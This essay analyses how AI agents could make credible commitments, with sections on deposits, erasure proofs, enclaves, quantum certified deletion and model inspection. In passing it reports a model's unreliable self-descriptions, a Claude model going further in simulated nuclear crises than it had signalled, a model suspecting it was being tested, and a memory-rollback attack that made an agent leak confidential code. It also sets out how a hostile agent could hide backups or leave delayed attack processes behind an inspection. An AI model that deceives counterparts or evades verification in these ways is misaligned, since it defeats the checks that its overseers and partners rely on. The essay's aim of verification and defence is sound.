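How large a sacrifice looks can depend on the unit used to measure it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage, which gives the main aims as better security for the model's weights and better alignment, so that the model's behaviour more closely matches what its developers intend.

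A company made this decision about its own training, and nobody offered it as part of a truce. But Amodei described Anthropic's voluntary steps as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles", so it is fair to ask how strongly they demonstrate that belief.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead estimated how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Its model suggests a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's research continues while the training run is on hold.

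Both figures could be right. A competitor would compare the six weeks with Anthropic's lead, and someone worried about dangerous AI would care more about the two or three days. To judge the company's intentions, an observer would need to know how much a reckless developer would have lost by announcing the same delay.

There is little evidence on how much the delay cost Anthropic. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, and Anthropic had been trading for less than two weeks, so the rise doesn't prove that the delay was free. But it is hard to argue that shareholders visibly lost money because of it. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay might fall in a natural gap between training runs, while the company's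 computers were busy with later stages of training. In that case, a reckless developer could have made the same announcement at little cost. Another commenter replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause.

Anthropic may have given up more by moving staff. Nolan also reports that it had reassigned dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. The company loses the work they would otherwise have done, which doesn't appear in any announcement.

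Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones. The wait is shorter than the one-time six-week delay to a training run, but it repeats with every such model. Lifland estimates that, if the policy stayed in place throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

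### Gains that grow after the promise

A cost that is large enough today may be too small later. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. If the United States promised restraint and then acquired AI that let it destroy its rivals almost without risk, it would gain far more by breaking its word. A sum that seems enormous now might also seem trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer.

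Penalties that depend on other people can shrink for the same reason. Voters may not mind a broken promise to an adversary if breaking it seems to benefit their own country, and other states can punish the country only if it still needs to deal with them. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, because the country would give up the chance to prosper with its reputation intact, but they doubt it would be enough.

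The problem appears in a milder form between A and B. Suppose A deposits $60,000, and the amount a hostile A could gain by attacking grows by 5% a month as B takes on more business. A hostile A that would gain $50,000 today would gain about $57,900 after three months and $60,800 after four. It could keep the truce for four months, then attack and still profit after losing the deposit. B's expected loss would return to $12,000, even though the deposit hadn't changed.

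B should therefore base the cost on the most A could gain at any time before the truce ends. For a year-long truce, that means a deposit of about $90,000. Or B could agree to a three-month truce and then renegotiate. Both remedies work because B can put some limit on the growth. If A's abilities might improve suddenly, for instance if its operator switches to a much better model, B can't be confident in any fixed amount for long.

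Patell and Guest describe a second difficulty, the type shift problem, in which the sender's intentions change. A government can get new leaders, or its current leaders can change their minds, perhaps because new power tempts them. An agent's intentions could change overnight if its operator replaced the model or rewrote the instructions. Burning money doesn't protect against this, because at best it shows what A intended on the day of the burn. A deposit still deters A after its intentions change, as long as whoever now controls A would mind losing the money.

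Doubt can make the sender's task easier, however. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may be unsure whether such overwhelming power is possible, whether the United States is about to get it, and whether the United States would use it to destroy them. If the rival gives each of these a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, it estimates a 12.5% chance of being destroyed. A signal that halves the third probability lowers this to about 6%, which might be low enough to prevent a war even though the signal proves nothing. The rival may also expect the American lead to be temporary, in which case the promise only has to hold until the rival catches up. Similarly, A doesn't have to remove all doubt to meet B's 4% limit.

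### What an agent values

All these calculations measure A's preferences in dollars. If A simply does what its operator wants, B can estimate what the operator would gain. Estimating A's preferences is harder if its behaviour also depends on dispositions from training, because an agent that doesn't care about money may not care about losing a deposit. In Perrault and Wilder's experiment, models differed greatly in how much they valued even their own instance's survival.

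B can't rely on asking A what it wants, because a hostile A would lie and even a sincere model's self-description can be unreliable, as Sol's was in that experiment. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), a study of how models play a cooperation game, cites earlier research that also suggests models' self-descriptions can be unreliable.

Watching A in small matters can mislead B too. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models played the leaders of rival states in simulated nuclear crises, where they announced what they would do and then acted. When little was at stake, Claude reliably did what it had signalled, which built its credibility. Once a crisis reached the nuclear level, it consistently went further than it had signalled. A counterpart that had tested Claude's word on minor issues would have been wrong to trust its signals at that level. By contrast, GPT-5.2 kept signalling and showing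 restraint in the games without a fixed end. These were simulations, and a model may behave differently when it controls something real, but the results are a reason to distrust a record that consists only of promises kept when little was at stake.

B also can't safely rely on what it knows about other agents. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that how models cooperate varies by provider and generation. A test of last year's model may be a poor guide to this year's, even if the agent's name hasn't changed.

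B can partly avoid the problem by requiring A to risk losing the same kind of thing it would gain. Suppose A would attack B to capture 1,000 of its bookings. A could sign an enforceable contract to hand over 1,200 of its own bookings if it attacks. B then doesn't need to know what a booking is worth to A, because A would lose more bookings than it gained. This fails if A wants something else, such as to put B out of business however much it loses.

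Taking away A's means of attack avoids the problem more completely. If A loses the only access key, it can't attack with that key, whatever it wants. If A could buy another key, its values matter again, because B has to estimate how much A would pay for one.

### How people judge the size of a cost

A cost can be large enough in theory and still fail to persuade people. In December 2017, Quek tested each of his four kinds of cost in a survey experiment with 1,707 American adults. Each participant read that Country X had threatened to go to war with Country Z unless Z withdrew from a disputed territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly. They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

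| Kind of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied-hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For sunk and tied-hands costs, a high cost made the threat more credible, but a low one did no better than none. Ratings were slightly lower at cost 2 than at cost 0, though the differences could be chance. Quek connects this with Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve, because a determined sender would have accepted a higher cost. Installment costs had the weakest effect, and the difference between no cost and a high cost could also be chance. People may discount costs that the sender hasn't incurred yet.

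Reducible costs were the exception, with credibility rising at each step, even from 0 to 2. In this experiment, X had already paid and would get the full amount back if it carried out the threat. Quek suggests that people find it natural for someone to act to recover what they have paid, but he leaves testing this to later work.

The rows are hard to compare because the wording alone seems to have shifted people's answers more than most of the costs did. At a cost of 0, the average ratings still range from 3.11 to 4.45 across the four versions.

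*Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) reports earlier experiments on both senders and receivers. Players randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts. But receivers were no more likely to back down when they saw the sunk cost than when they didn't. About half of those who received a free threat backed down anyway.

The size of the cost may partly explain why receivers didn't respond to it in the earlier games. Those games used a cost of 2 on a scale of 10, which also had no effect in the later survey. But in the games, a cost of 2 was large enough that only resolved senders should have paid it, so receivers who worked through the incentives would have responded. They may have considered how big the cost looked rather than who would be willing to pay it.

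Experienced politicians may do better. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* reports a survey experiment in which both sunk and tied-hands costs made resolve more believable to members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. How much each member believed the signals depended on their general outlook on foreign policy, not on their political or military experience.

These experiments all tested threats, and a peace offer may be harder to believe. In *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on the American public, people took the mobilization of a small part of an army as convincing evidence of hostility, but didn't see the removal of even a large part as conciliatory. An honest A should therefore expect some human counterparts to dismiss a sacrifice that is large enough by the arithmetic.

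### Language models as receivers

B may itself run on a language model, and researchers have hardly studied how such models respond to costly signals. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) reports the closest experiment, which used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imitate people in a well-known study.

One agent watched a player keep all of a $10 endowment instead of sharing it, and could pay $2 of its own money to take $6 from that player. A second agent learned whether the first had paid, then decided how much of its own money to send to the first. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the first agent chose how much to return. Paying to punish selfishness was thus a costly signal of trustworthiness.

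At first, the signal had no effect. The second agents sent about 48% of their money whether or not the first agent had punished, although agents that had punished were more trustworthy, returning 59% of what they received compared with 49% for the others. Cross and colleagues then added a prompt that told the second agents to consider what kind of person their partner was and how that partner might respond. With that prompt, the second agents sent 50% to agents that had punished and 41% to those that hadn't, a relative difference of 22%. In the original study, people sent 62% and 45%.

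The cost was always $2, so the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4o would have trusted a partner more for paying $5, or whether it would have noticed that a cost was too small to deter a cheat. The agents also had invented personalities, because without them every agent punished. Newer models may reason about a partner without the extra prompt, but no published test seems to vary the size of the cost and measure how much a model's trust changes.

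Models can also respond to signals that cost nothing. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), language models playing simple games received numbers from one another. Their choices were associated with features of numbers that another model had generated, but not with random numbers presented in the same way. This is useful when two agents want to coordinate, but it also means that a hostile A might influence B's decision with a free message. B's operator could reduce this risk by having B write down A's possible gains, what an attack would cost A, and B's own potential loss before B reads anything A says about its motives.

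## Checking that the sacrifice happened and that no copy survives

B's calculations only help if A really made the sacrifice. Some sacrifices are easy to confirm. A burned coin leaves a public record, and a bank can say whether it holds a deposit. A deletion is much harder to confirm, because B has to establish that no copy remains. Seeing one copy of a disruption tool is enough to show B that A has it, but to learn that A no longer has one, B would have to rule out every device that might hold a copy. B can check a single device, but it has no list of them all, which could include A's other machines, servers rented under other names, and a memory stick in the operator's desk.

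### What a hidden backup does to the deletion

Suppose A has deleted the tool and can't rebuild it or hire a replacement, so only a hidden backup could undo the deletion. B puts the chance that a hostile A has such a backup at 30%. The deletion is then worthless in 30% of those cases, however expensive the tool was, because restoring the file costs only $5.

As before, B thinks there is a 20% chance that A is hostile. B would lose $200,000 in an attack and would save $8,000 by dropping its guard.

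| Chance that a hostile A kept a backup | Probability of an attack | B's expected loss | B's result after saving $8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | $0 | +$8,000 |
| 10% | 2% | $4,000 | +$4,000 |
| 20% | 4% | $8,000 | $0 |
| 30% | 6% | $12,000 | −$4,000 |
| 100% | 20% | $40,000 | −$32,000 |

B should keep its guard up unless it can get the 30% below 20%.

The estimate has to be about hostile agents, because the share of all agents with backups is misleading. Many honest operators keep backups. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes saving an agent's state and restoring it after an interruption as an increasingly basic way to recover from failures. But a hostile A has a much stronger reason to make a backup before it offers the deletion, since copying one file preserves its ability to carry out a $50,000 attack. Suppose 30 out of every 100 agents have a hidden backup, and all 20 hostile agents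 are among them. B then faces a 20% chance of an attack, the same as if no agent had deleted anything.

A deposit could make up for B's doubt, but 30% of $50,000 would not be enough, because a hostile A knows whether it has a backup. If it does, it will compare the deposit with the full $50,000.

A check that finds hidden backups would help more. Out of 100 agents, 6 are hostile and have a backup. If a check exposes 3 of them and no honest agent fails it, 3 dangerous agents remain among 97. The probability of an attack falls to about 3.1%, which is below B's 4% limit, so B can stop guarding against one. A check that exposes fewer than about 35% of the hostile agents' backups leaves the probability above that limit.

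### How to prove that a device is empty

For a single small device, B could use a proof of secure erasure, which works by filling the device's memory with something else. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) introduced the idea for devices, such as wireless sensors, that might be carrying malware.

1. *Fill.* The verifier sends the device random data exactly as large as its writable memory.
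2. *Store.* The device writes the data over everything it held before.
3. *Answer.* The device sends the data back, and the verifier compares it with the original.

Random data doesn't compress, so a device that kept 1,000 bytes of its old contents would have no room for 1,000 bytes of the new data and couldn't send those missing bytes back.

Returning everything doubles the traffic, so Perito and Tsudik also designed a version with a short reply. The device computes a checksum that requires a key, and the last part of the data, at least 128 bits long, serves as the key. The device can't begin until the key arrives, and by then it must have stored everything else. An ordinary hash wouldn't ensure this, because the device could calculate it as the data arrived and throw the data away. On a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the data took about 59 seconds and the fastest checksum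 took another 28.

To save time, the verifier can check a random sample of the memory. Perito and Tsudik consider a verifier that checks 512 of a device's 5,120 memory blocks. If the device kept 1% of its old contents, the verifier would catch it with probability 1 − 0.99⁵¹², or about 99.4% (they give 99.94%, which looks like a slip). Sampling is much worse at finding something small. A password or an encryption key fits in one block, and the same check would miss it about 90% of the time.

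The proof assumes that the verifier knows how much memory the device has and that nobody has modified the hardware. A small part of the memory must be read-only, so that malware can't change the program that runs the protocol. The device also must not get outside help while it answers.

Sending so much data can be slow. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) summarizes a 2011 method by Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs that sends less. The verifier sends a short random number, and the device uses it to compute a large set of values that should fill its whole memory. The verifier then asks for some of these values and allows little time to answer. A device that hadn't stored them would have to recompute them, which should take too long. However, the work grows with the square of the memory size, so a device with twice the memory has to do four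 times as much.

### When the device has a helper

A device that can forward the verifier's questions to another computer can pass the test without erasing anything. Perito and Tsudik suggested jamming the device's radio during the test. Trujillo-Rasua (2019), in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers*, objects that jamming doesn't always work and may be illegal on some frequencies. Trujillo-Rasua also proves that no protocol can succeed if the other computer can be arbitrarily close to the verifier, but that a secure protocol is possible if it must stay some minimum distance away, however small.

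*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) presents three protocols for checking that a device has erased its memory, with bounds on how often a cheating device can pass. The device first fills its memory, using data from the verifier in one protocol and data it computes from a short message in the other two. It then has to answer a series of quick questions about randomly chosen parts of that memory, and the verifier times each reply. If the device consults a helper 300 kilometres away, the reply takes at least 2 milliseconds longer, because no signal travels faster than light.

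Timing works well if the device is alone in a room with the verifier. But a server in a data centre may have thousands of other machines within a few metres that could help it, and their replies would arrive almost as quickly as its own.

### Measurements on real devices

Gil-Pons and colleagues tested seven protocols on three small Texas Instruments processors, with a laptop about a metre away as the verifier. One was Karame and Li's variant of Perito and Tsudik's protocol. Another, by Karvelas and Kiayias, needs fewer steps than the 2011 protocol but guarantees erasure of only 1/32 of the memory. The table gives the total time in seconds with the fastest hash function for each device.

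| Protocol | Share of memory erased | Withstands a distant helper | F5529 (2 KB) | FR5994 (2 KB) | CC2652 (8 KB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik | All | No | 2.9 | 2.4 | 23.2 |
| Karame and Li | All | No | 2.9 | 2.4 | 23.3 |
| Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs | All | No | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Karvelas and Kiayias | 1/32 | No | 16.7 | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| Bursuc and colleagues, data from the verifier | 90% | Yes | 6.8 | 6.8 | 29.7 |
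| Bursuc and colleagues, computed data | 90% | Yes | 31.1 | 13.3 | 8.7 |
| Bursuc and colleagues, lighter version | 90% | Yes | 18.3 | 9.3 | 7.2 |

The experiments erased only 2 to 8 kilobytes, although the devices have between 138 and 440 kilobytes of memory. The experiments on the 2024 protocols used 71 timed questions, enough to guarantee, with a one in 1,000 chance of error, that the device has erased 90% of the chosen memory. Guaranteeing 99% would take hundreds of questions. The remaining 10% of 8 kilobytes is about 800 bytes, which can hold 25 32-byte encryption keys.

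These experiments all erased far less storage than a server has. The simplest protocol might still be practical on a server, since sending a terabyte of random data over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take a little over two hours. But B would have to know how much storage the server has, and an operator can easily plug in another drive.

### Copies made earlier

A successful proof shows that one device was full, or nearly full, of the verifier's data at one moment. It doesn't show whether A sent the tool to another machine beforehand or will download it again afterwards.

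The protocols were designed for tasks like removing malware from a sensor, which succeed even if the same malware survives on thousands of other computers. But B needs to know whether A has a copy on another computer. However many times A fills its own machine with random data, the chance that it has a backup elsewhere stays at 30%.

An honest A may also have copies it doesn't know about. An agent's model continually writes new notes based on old ones, so a door code a user mentions once may turn up in a summary, a profile, and last night's backup. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) planted 71 secrets in ten long conversations, let a language model write the agent's memory, and then told the system to forget them. After ordinary deletion, an attacker with all the files and current keys could recover 70 of the 71. They also found that the delete function of mem0,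 a widely available memory program, writes the deleted text into a history table.

Ameur and colleagues encrypt each note with a key that depends on the keys of everything the model saw when it wrote the note. To forget a message, the system destroys its key, which makes every note derived from the message unreadable, including copies in backups that nobody has located. In the test, the attacker recovered none of the secrets. When each note had its own independent key, the attacker recovered 67 secrets, because destroying one key left the derived notes readable.

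An honest agent can lose a lot of memory this way. When the model summarized whole sessions, forgetting 1% of the messages made 73% of its notes unreadable. The figure fell to 3.8% when the model wrote each note from four messages at a time.

*MemTrust* (2026) also recommends destroying keys, because physical deletion in a cloud is "nearly impossible to verify". But this doesn't make B's check any easier. If A encrypted the tool and all its backups with one key, B would have to be sure that no copy of the key survives, and a key is even easier to hide than a tool. Ameur and colleagues acknowledge that no storage scheme can erase data that someone has already copied out of the system. They also assume that the system's owner wants to forget and that the attacker arrives later, whereas in the truce the owner may be the attacker.

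### Hardware that lets an agent forget credibly

B would have better evidence if the key had never been anywhere A could copy it. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, often called an enclave, that even the machine's owner can't read or change.

- *Sealed storage* encrypts the program's files with a key held by the processor. In Intel's SGX system, the key depends on both the machine and the program or its developer, so a different machine can't open the files.
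- *Remote attestation* is a signed statement from the hardware about which program it is running. The statement contains a hash of the program, which B can compare with the hash of a version it has examined.

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) proposes using such hardware to let AI agents commit to forgetting. Game theory usually assumes that players remember everything they have seen and done. People can't prove they have forgotten something, and an AI agent could keep a hidden copy. But if the agent learns a secret inside an enclave, and B has checked that the program there erases it and never sends it out, B has good reason to believe the secret is gone.

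Forgetting can benefit the agent that forgets. In one of Schlegel and Sun's examples, a shop sees the same customer on two days and knows only that the most the customer would pay is equally likely to be any amount up to $1. If the shop remembers the first day, a customer who buys then can expect a higher price on the second, so some customers decline a first-day price they would otherwise accept. The shop charges $0.30 on the first day. On the second, it charges $0.60 if the customer bought and $0.30 if not, and it earns an average of $0.45 over the two days. A shop that forgets overnight can charge $0.50 on both days and earn an average of $0.50, but only if customers believe that it forgets.

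The same idea could help rivals negotiate. Schlegel and Sun imagine two countries whose generals inspect each other's weapons, agree on who would win a war, and then forget the details, so that neither can use them in an attack. Similarly, A could send an instance in an enclave to examine B's booking system. The instance would report only whether B had dropped its guard, then erase everything else it had learned.

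This works because the secret never leaves the enclave. A's disruption tool already existed outside one, so A could attest that an enclave doesn't contain the tool while keeping a copy on an ordinary laptop. The hardware would help verify the deletion only if A had built the tool inside the enclave, under a program that never let it out.

*One-Time Programs* describes a related design in which a memory device stores two keys, releases one on request, and then destroys itself. With enough of these devices, someone can build a program that runs only once. If A's tool had existed only in that form, using it once would have destroyed it.

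Schlegel and Sun note that researchers have extracted information from enclaves by observing side effects, such as the timing of memory access. B also has to trust the manufacturer that signs the statements. Protected computing on recent Nvidia processors slows models by no more than about 7%, so speed is less of a problem.

### Restored states and duplicated programs

Even if A kept its tool inside an enclave from the start, the operator might be able to preserve it without breaking the encryption. They could return the program to an earlier saved state (a rollback), or run two copies and let only one delete the tool (cloning).

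A rollback works because an old sealed file is still genuine. A signature can show that nobody has altered the file, but not that it is the latest version. In *ElephantAgent*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a rollback on an agent whose memory listed which service could review confidential code. The organization had withdrawn its approval of one service, but restoring the older memory brought the approval back. The agent then sent that service confidential code in all 10 trials. Each of five existing defences failed in at least 7 of 10 trials.

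The usual protection is a counter that only goes up. Suppose the program saves its state as version 41, deletes the tool, and saves again as version 42. The counter is now at 42, so if the operator loads version 41, the program detects the mismatch and stops. However, *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) points out that a program can't easily distinguish a rollback from a crash. If the power fails after the counter reaches 42 but before the file is saved, the machine also restarts with version 41, even though nobody tampered with it. The counter is also normally tied to one machine, so moving the program to another server requires the help of a trusted party.

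Jin and colleagues instead keep a record of the latest state on separate protected machines and check it before each step the agent takes, because a record stored with the agent's files would be rolled back with them. Their system stopped the rollback in all 10 trials and made coding tasks take 2% to 7% longer. B can rely on such a record only if A's operator can't restore an old version of it too.

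Counters don't reliably prevent cloning, because two copies that load the current version at the same moment can both find that the number matches. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) examined 72 applications designed for Intel's enclaves and found 14 that were vulnerable to cloning, including three with counters that protected them from rollback. Intel acknowledges that its system can't distinguish two enclaves running the same program on the same machine. One of A's copies could therefore delete the tool and provide a valid attestation while another copy kept the tool.

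Briongos and colleagues describe several defences. A trusted third party or a shared ledger can track which copy is official. One application reserves every counter on the machine when it starts, which prevents a second copy from starting but also blocks any other program that needs a counter. The researchers' own tool, CloneBuster, detects copies by how they push each other's data out of the processor's fast memory. It was highly accurate even with a demanding program running in the background. It only finds copies on the same machine, which is the case that sealed storage doesn't cover.

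### Quantum certified deletion

All these methods have to work around the fact that ordinary data is easy to copy. But the laws of physics prevent anyone from perfectly copying an unknown quantum state. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, use this to let someone prove they have deleted an encrypted message.

They compare it to returning a locked safe. Someone who returns the safe unopened can't read its contents, even if they get the key later. Returning an ordinary encrypted file doesn't prove that the person can't read it later, because they may have kept a copy that the key will open.

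In Broadbent and Islam's scheme, the sender encodes each random bit in a quantum particle, using one of two settings. Measuring the particle in the same setting reveals the bit, while measuring it in the other gives a random result and destroys the bit.

1. The sender uses the bits in the first setting to scramble the message, and keeps a record of the bits in the second setting as a check. The recipient doesn't know which particles are which.
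2. To delete the message, the recipient measures every particle in the second setting and reports the results. This destroys the bits needed to unscramble the message.
3. The sender compares the results with its record of the check bits.

A recipient that measured everything in the first setting, hoping to read the message later, would have to guess the check bits. It would guess all 20 correctly about once in a million attempts. The sender must withhold the key until it has the results, because a recipient with both the particles and the key could read the message and still produce a convincing proof.

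That condition rules out A's tool and its model's weights. They are ordinary files that A has always been able to read and copy, and encoding them in quantum particles now wouldn't affect any copies A had already made. Even if someone had encoded the weights this way from the start, A could prove their deletion only if it had never decoded them, and therefore never run the model.

Certified deletion is better suited to something A holds but has never opened. Suppose B gives A an encrypted emergency password to use if B's system fails. When the arrangement ends, A could prove it had given up any chance of reading the password. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) considers a similar case, in which a user stores encrypted data on a quantum cloud server. It also extends the method to public-key encryption and to senders that communicate over ordinary channels. The recipient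 still needs quantum equipment and has to preserve the particles until it reads or deletes the data.

### Reading the agent instead

B asks for a sacrifice because it can't see what A intends. If B could confirm from A's code or internals that A means to keep the peace, A might not have to give anything up. Leskelä argues for this kind of transparency in *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*. Countries spend heavily on weapons and monitoring partly because they can't bind themselves to peaceful agreements. AI systems that could inspect each other, or let a trusted third party do so, might avoid much of that expense.

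Game theorists have studied a simple version in which each player submits a program that can read the other's. For example, a program might cooperate only if the other program's text is identical to its own. Two copies of this program will cooperate even in a game where each would otherwise do better by cheating.

Transparency has advantages over a sacrifice. An honest A can show its intentions to 20 counterparts without weakening the evidence, and it keeps its tool for legitimate work. A may have to reveal trade secrets or weaknesses to a rival, but an inspector running in an enclave could limit what B learns. Both sides of a truce also have a reason to cooperate with the inspection. Leskelä points out that this makes peaceful promises easier to verify than threats, because the target of a threat has little reason to help prove the threat is serious.

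But today's AI systems are large neural networks, and reading their weights is very different from reading a short program. Leskelä doubts that even a much more capable system could reliably interpret them, and notes that after years of work researchers still don't fully understand a worm with 302 neurons. A commenter on the essay replied that the comparison may be unfair, because researchers know how the worm's neurons connect but not how strong the connections are. An inspector could know the strength of every connection in an AI model.

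Another commenter suggested that agents could run copies of each other in invented situations, including some with a chance to betray a partner, and observe how the copies behave. This avoids interpreting the weights, but a model may behave well because the situation looks like a test. In Perrault and Wilder's experiment, GLM's output sometimes included a suspicion that it was being tested.

Inspection can also help if A claims to have removed a capability from its model. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey, divides the available checks into those that test a model's behaviour and those that examine its parameters, and describes the second kind as typically more reliable. Both kinds cover only the model that A provides. B would need remote attestation to confirm that A is running that model, and even then A could be running the old one elsewhere.

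Leskelä's most important objection would apply even if B could read A perfectly. Before becoming transparent, A might have secretly changed something in its surroundings or started processes that no longer depend on it, and checking for this would take a lot of work. A could give the tool to another agent, or schedule a program on a rented server to attack B in three months, and then erase its own memory of doing so. The A that B inspected would sincerely intend to keep the peace, but the attack would still happen. A's operator could also arrange this without telling A.

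B therefore needs evidence about what happened before the inspection, preferably from someone other than A. If a hosting company has logged all the data leaving A's machine since A built the tool, the logs might show a large transfer to an unknown server. They wouldn't show a copy that the operator made by hand. But if the logs would expose half of the backups that hostile agents keep, and B finds nothing suspicious in them, the chance of an attack falls from 6% to about 3.1%, which is low enough for B to stop guarding against one.

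## Choosing a sacrifice that stays irreversible

B needs logs and inspections because a deletion is hard to confirm. It could avoid much of that work by asking for a different sacrifice. A good one meets four conditions: A's copies can't undo it, A can't use it again to win over other counterparts, B can see that it happened, and a hostile A loses more by making it than an honest one would.

### Deposits

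A deposit with a third party does well on these tests. At 5% interest, locking up $60,000 for a year costs an honest A $3,000, while a hostile A loses the whole deposit for an attack that gains it $50,000, and can't get the money back by restoring a backup.

*Tempting the Agent* found that deposits work less well when money is expensive to lock up, so the interest matters. An honest A that could earn more than 33% a year elsewhere would lose over $20,000 by making the deposit, and would refuse.

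A bigger problem is that B may not be able to prove every attack. If it can prove only 60% of them, the deposit must exceed $50,000/0.6, or $83,333, which costs an honest A $4,167 in interest. The judge may also take the deposit from an A that did nothing wrong. A deposit of $83,333 would still deter an agent that planned to attack from the start. But an A that turned hostile during the truce would have less to lose by attacking, because it might lose the deposit even if it kept the peace. To deter A at that stage, the deposit must exceed $50,000 divided by the difference between A's chance of losing it after attacking and its chance of losing it after keeping the peace.

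| Chance that an honest A loses its deposit | Deposit must exceed | Expected cost to an honest A |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $83,333 | $4,167 |
| 5% | $90,909 | $9,091 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $15,000 |
| 15% | $111,111 | $22,222 |

At 15%, an honest A would refuse. Wrongful punishment hurts this arrangement much more than missed attacks do. If the judge never punished an innocent A, B would need to prove only about one attack in eight, provided A could afford a deposit of nearly $400,000.

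Like any other sacrifice, a deposit works for only one counterpart, so A needs 20 deposits for 20 counterparts. They would total $1,200,000 and cost an honest A $60,000 a year in interest, for truces worth $400,000. The holder should confirm to each counterpart that nobody else has a claim on its deposit.

An honest A may not have $1,200,000. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for an economy of AI agents, lets agents pool their deposits for a particular task. If one member breaks the rules, all the members lose money, though the offender loses the most. This helps agents with little capital but weakens the deterrent. If A bears 60% of a $60,000 loss, an attack costs it $36,000 and still earns it a profit of $14,000. B should therefore count only A's own share. The other members have a reason to keep bad agents out, but a careless or malicious pool manager could let them in.

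*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could deposit processor hours or prepaid AI credits instead of money, but leaves the details to later work. Hours on A's own machines have the same weakness as burned computing power, so credits that A bought from someone else are better. The paper also suggests withholding an agent's earnings until someone verifies its work, which would let an agent without savings build up a deposit from its income.

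### Who decides that A attacked

A deposit can sit in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out under fixed rules. But the program can read only what is on the blockchain's ledger, which won't show that someone disrupted B's bookings, so somebody has to report the disruption.

*AI-Governed Agent Architecture for Web-Trustworthy Tokenization of Alternative Assets* (2025) describes a system for trading assets as blockchain tokens in which important agents put up a deposit when they join. Another AI agent, the governance agent, assesses their conduct, and a smart contract deducts money from those judged malicious or negligent. The system logs who lost how much and why. For some decisions, such as approving an asset, the paper suggests requiring two independent agents to agree.

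A second judge could also help A and B. Suppose each judge recognizes 60% of real attacks and blames an honest A 10% of the time. If both have to agree and their errors are unrelated, they punish 36% of attacks and 1% of honest agents. The deposit has to rise from $100,000 to about $143,000, but the expected cost to an honest A falls from $15,000 to about $8,600. Two judges that run on the same model would probably share many errors, in which case the second would add little.

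The judges also depend on evidence from B, which may have a reason to lie. In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson studied a similar problem in business, where firms support their contracts with pledges that he called hostages. His *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) sets out a model of a buyer and a supplier. Suppose, for example, that the supplier must spend $10 on equipment that is useless for any other customer, and then $20 to make the product. The buyer can resell the product for a price equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and may cancel the order after learning that price.

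Without a pledge, the supplier has to charge about $35.50 to break even, because the buyer will cancel whenever the resale price is lower than that. If the buyer agrees to pay $10 for cancelling, the supplier can charge $30. The buyer then cancels less often and ends up about $1.20 better off on average, so a pledge can benefit the party that makes it.

Williamson warned that when the hostage is money, a supplier who stands to receive it may contrive a cancellation by withholding information, doing only the bare minimum, or invoking a technicality. B has the same temptation, because the truce saves it $8,000 and a successful accusation would bring it $60,000. Even if a false accusation ended the truce, B would gain on average by making one if the accusation had more than a 13% chance of being believed.

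When a hostage serves only to screen out bad partners, Williamson recommends offering something the other side doesn't value. His example is a king who loves his two daughters equally and should therefore send the ugly one. A's forfeited deposit could similarly go to a charity that neither side controls. B could still receive a small part of it. As long as B gets less than $8,000, it can't gain by lying, even if the judge always believes it. The judge and the holder should receive none of the money.

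If B gets nothing for proving an attack, though, a hostile A may be able to bribe B not to report it. If A offered $30,000, B would do better to accept than to prove the attack for nothing, and A would still make $20,000. An independent monitor that reports attacks without waiting for B would prevent this.

A reader of Williamson's 1983 article objects in online notes that the holder of a hostage will do whatever is best for itself when the time comes. This worry is reasonable for any deposit, so A and B should check who would profit if the holder wrongly kept the money or wrongly returned it.

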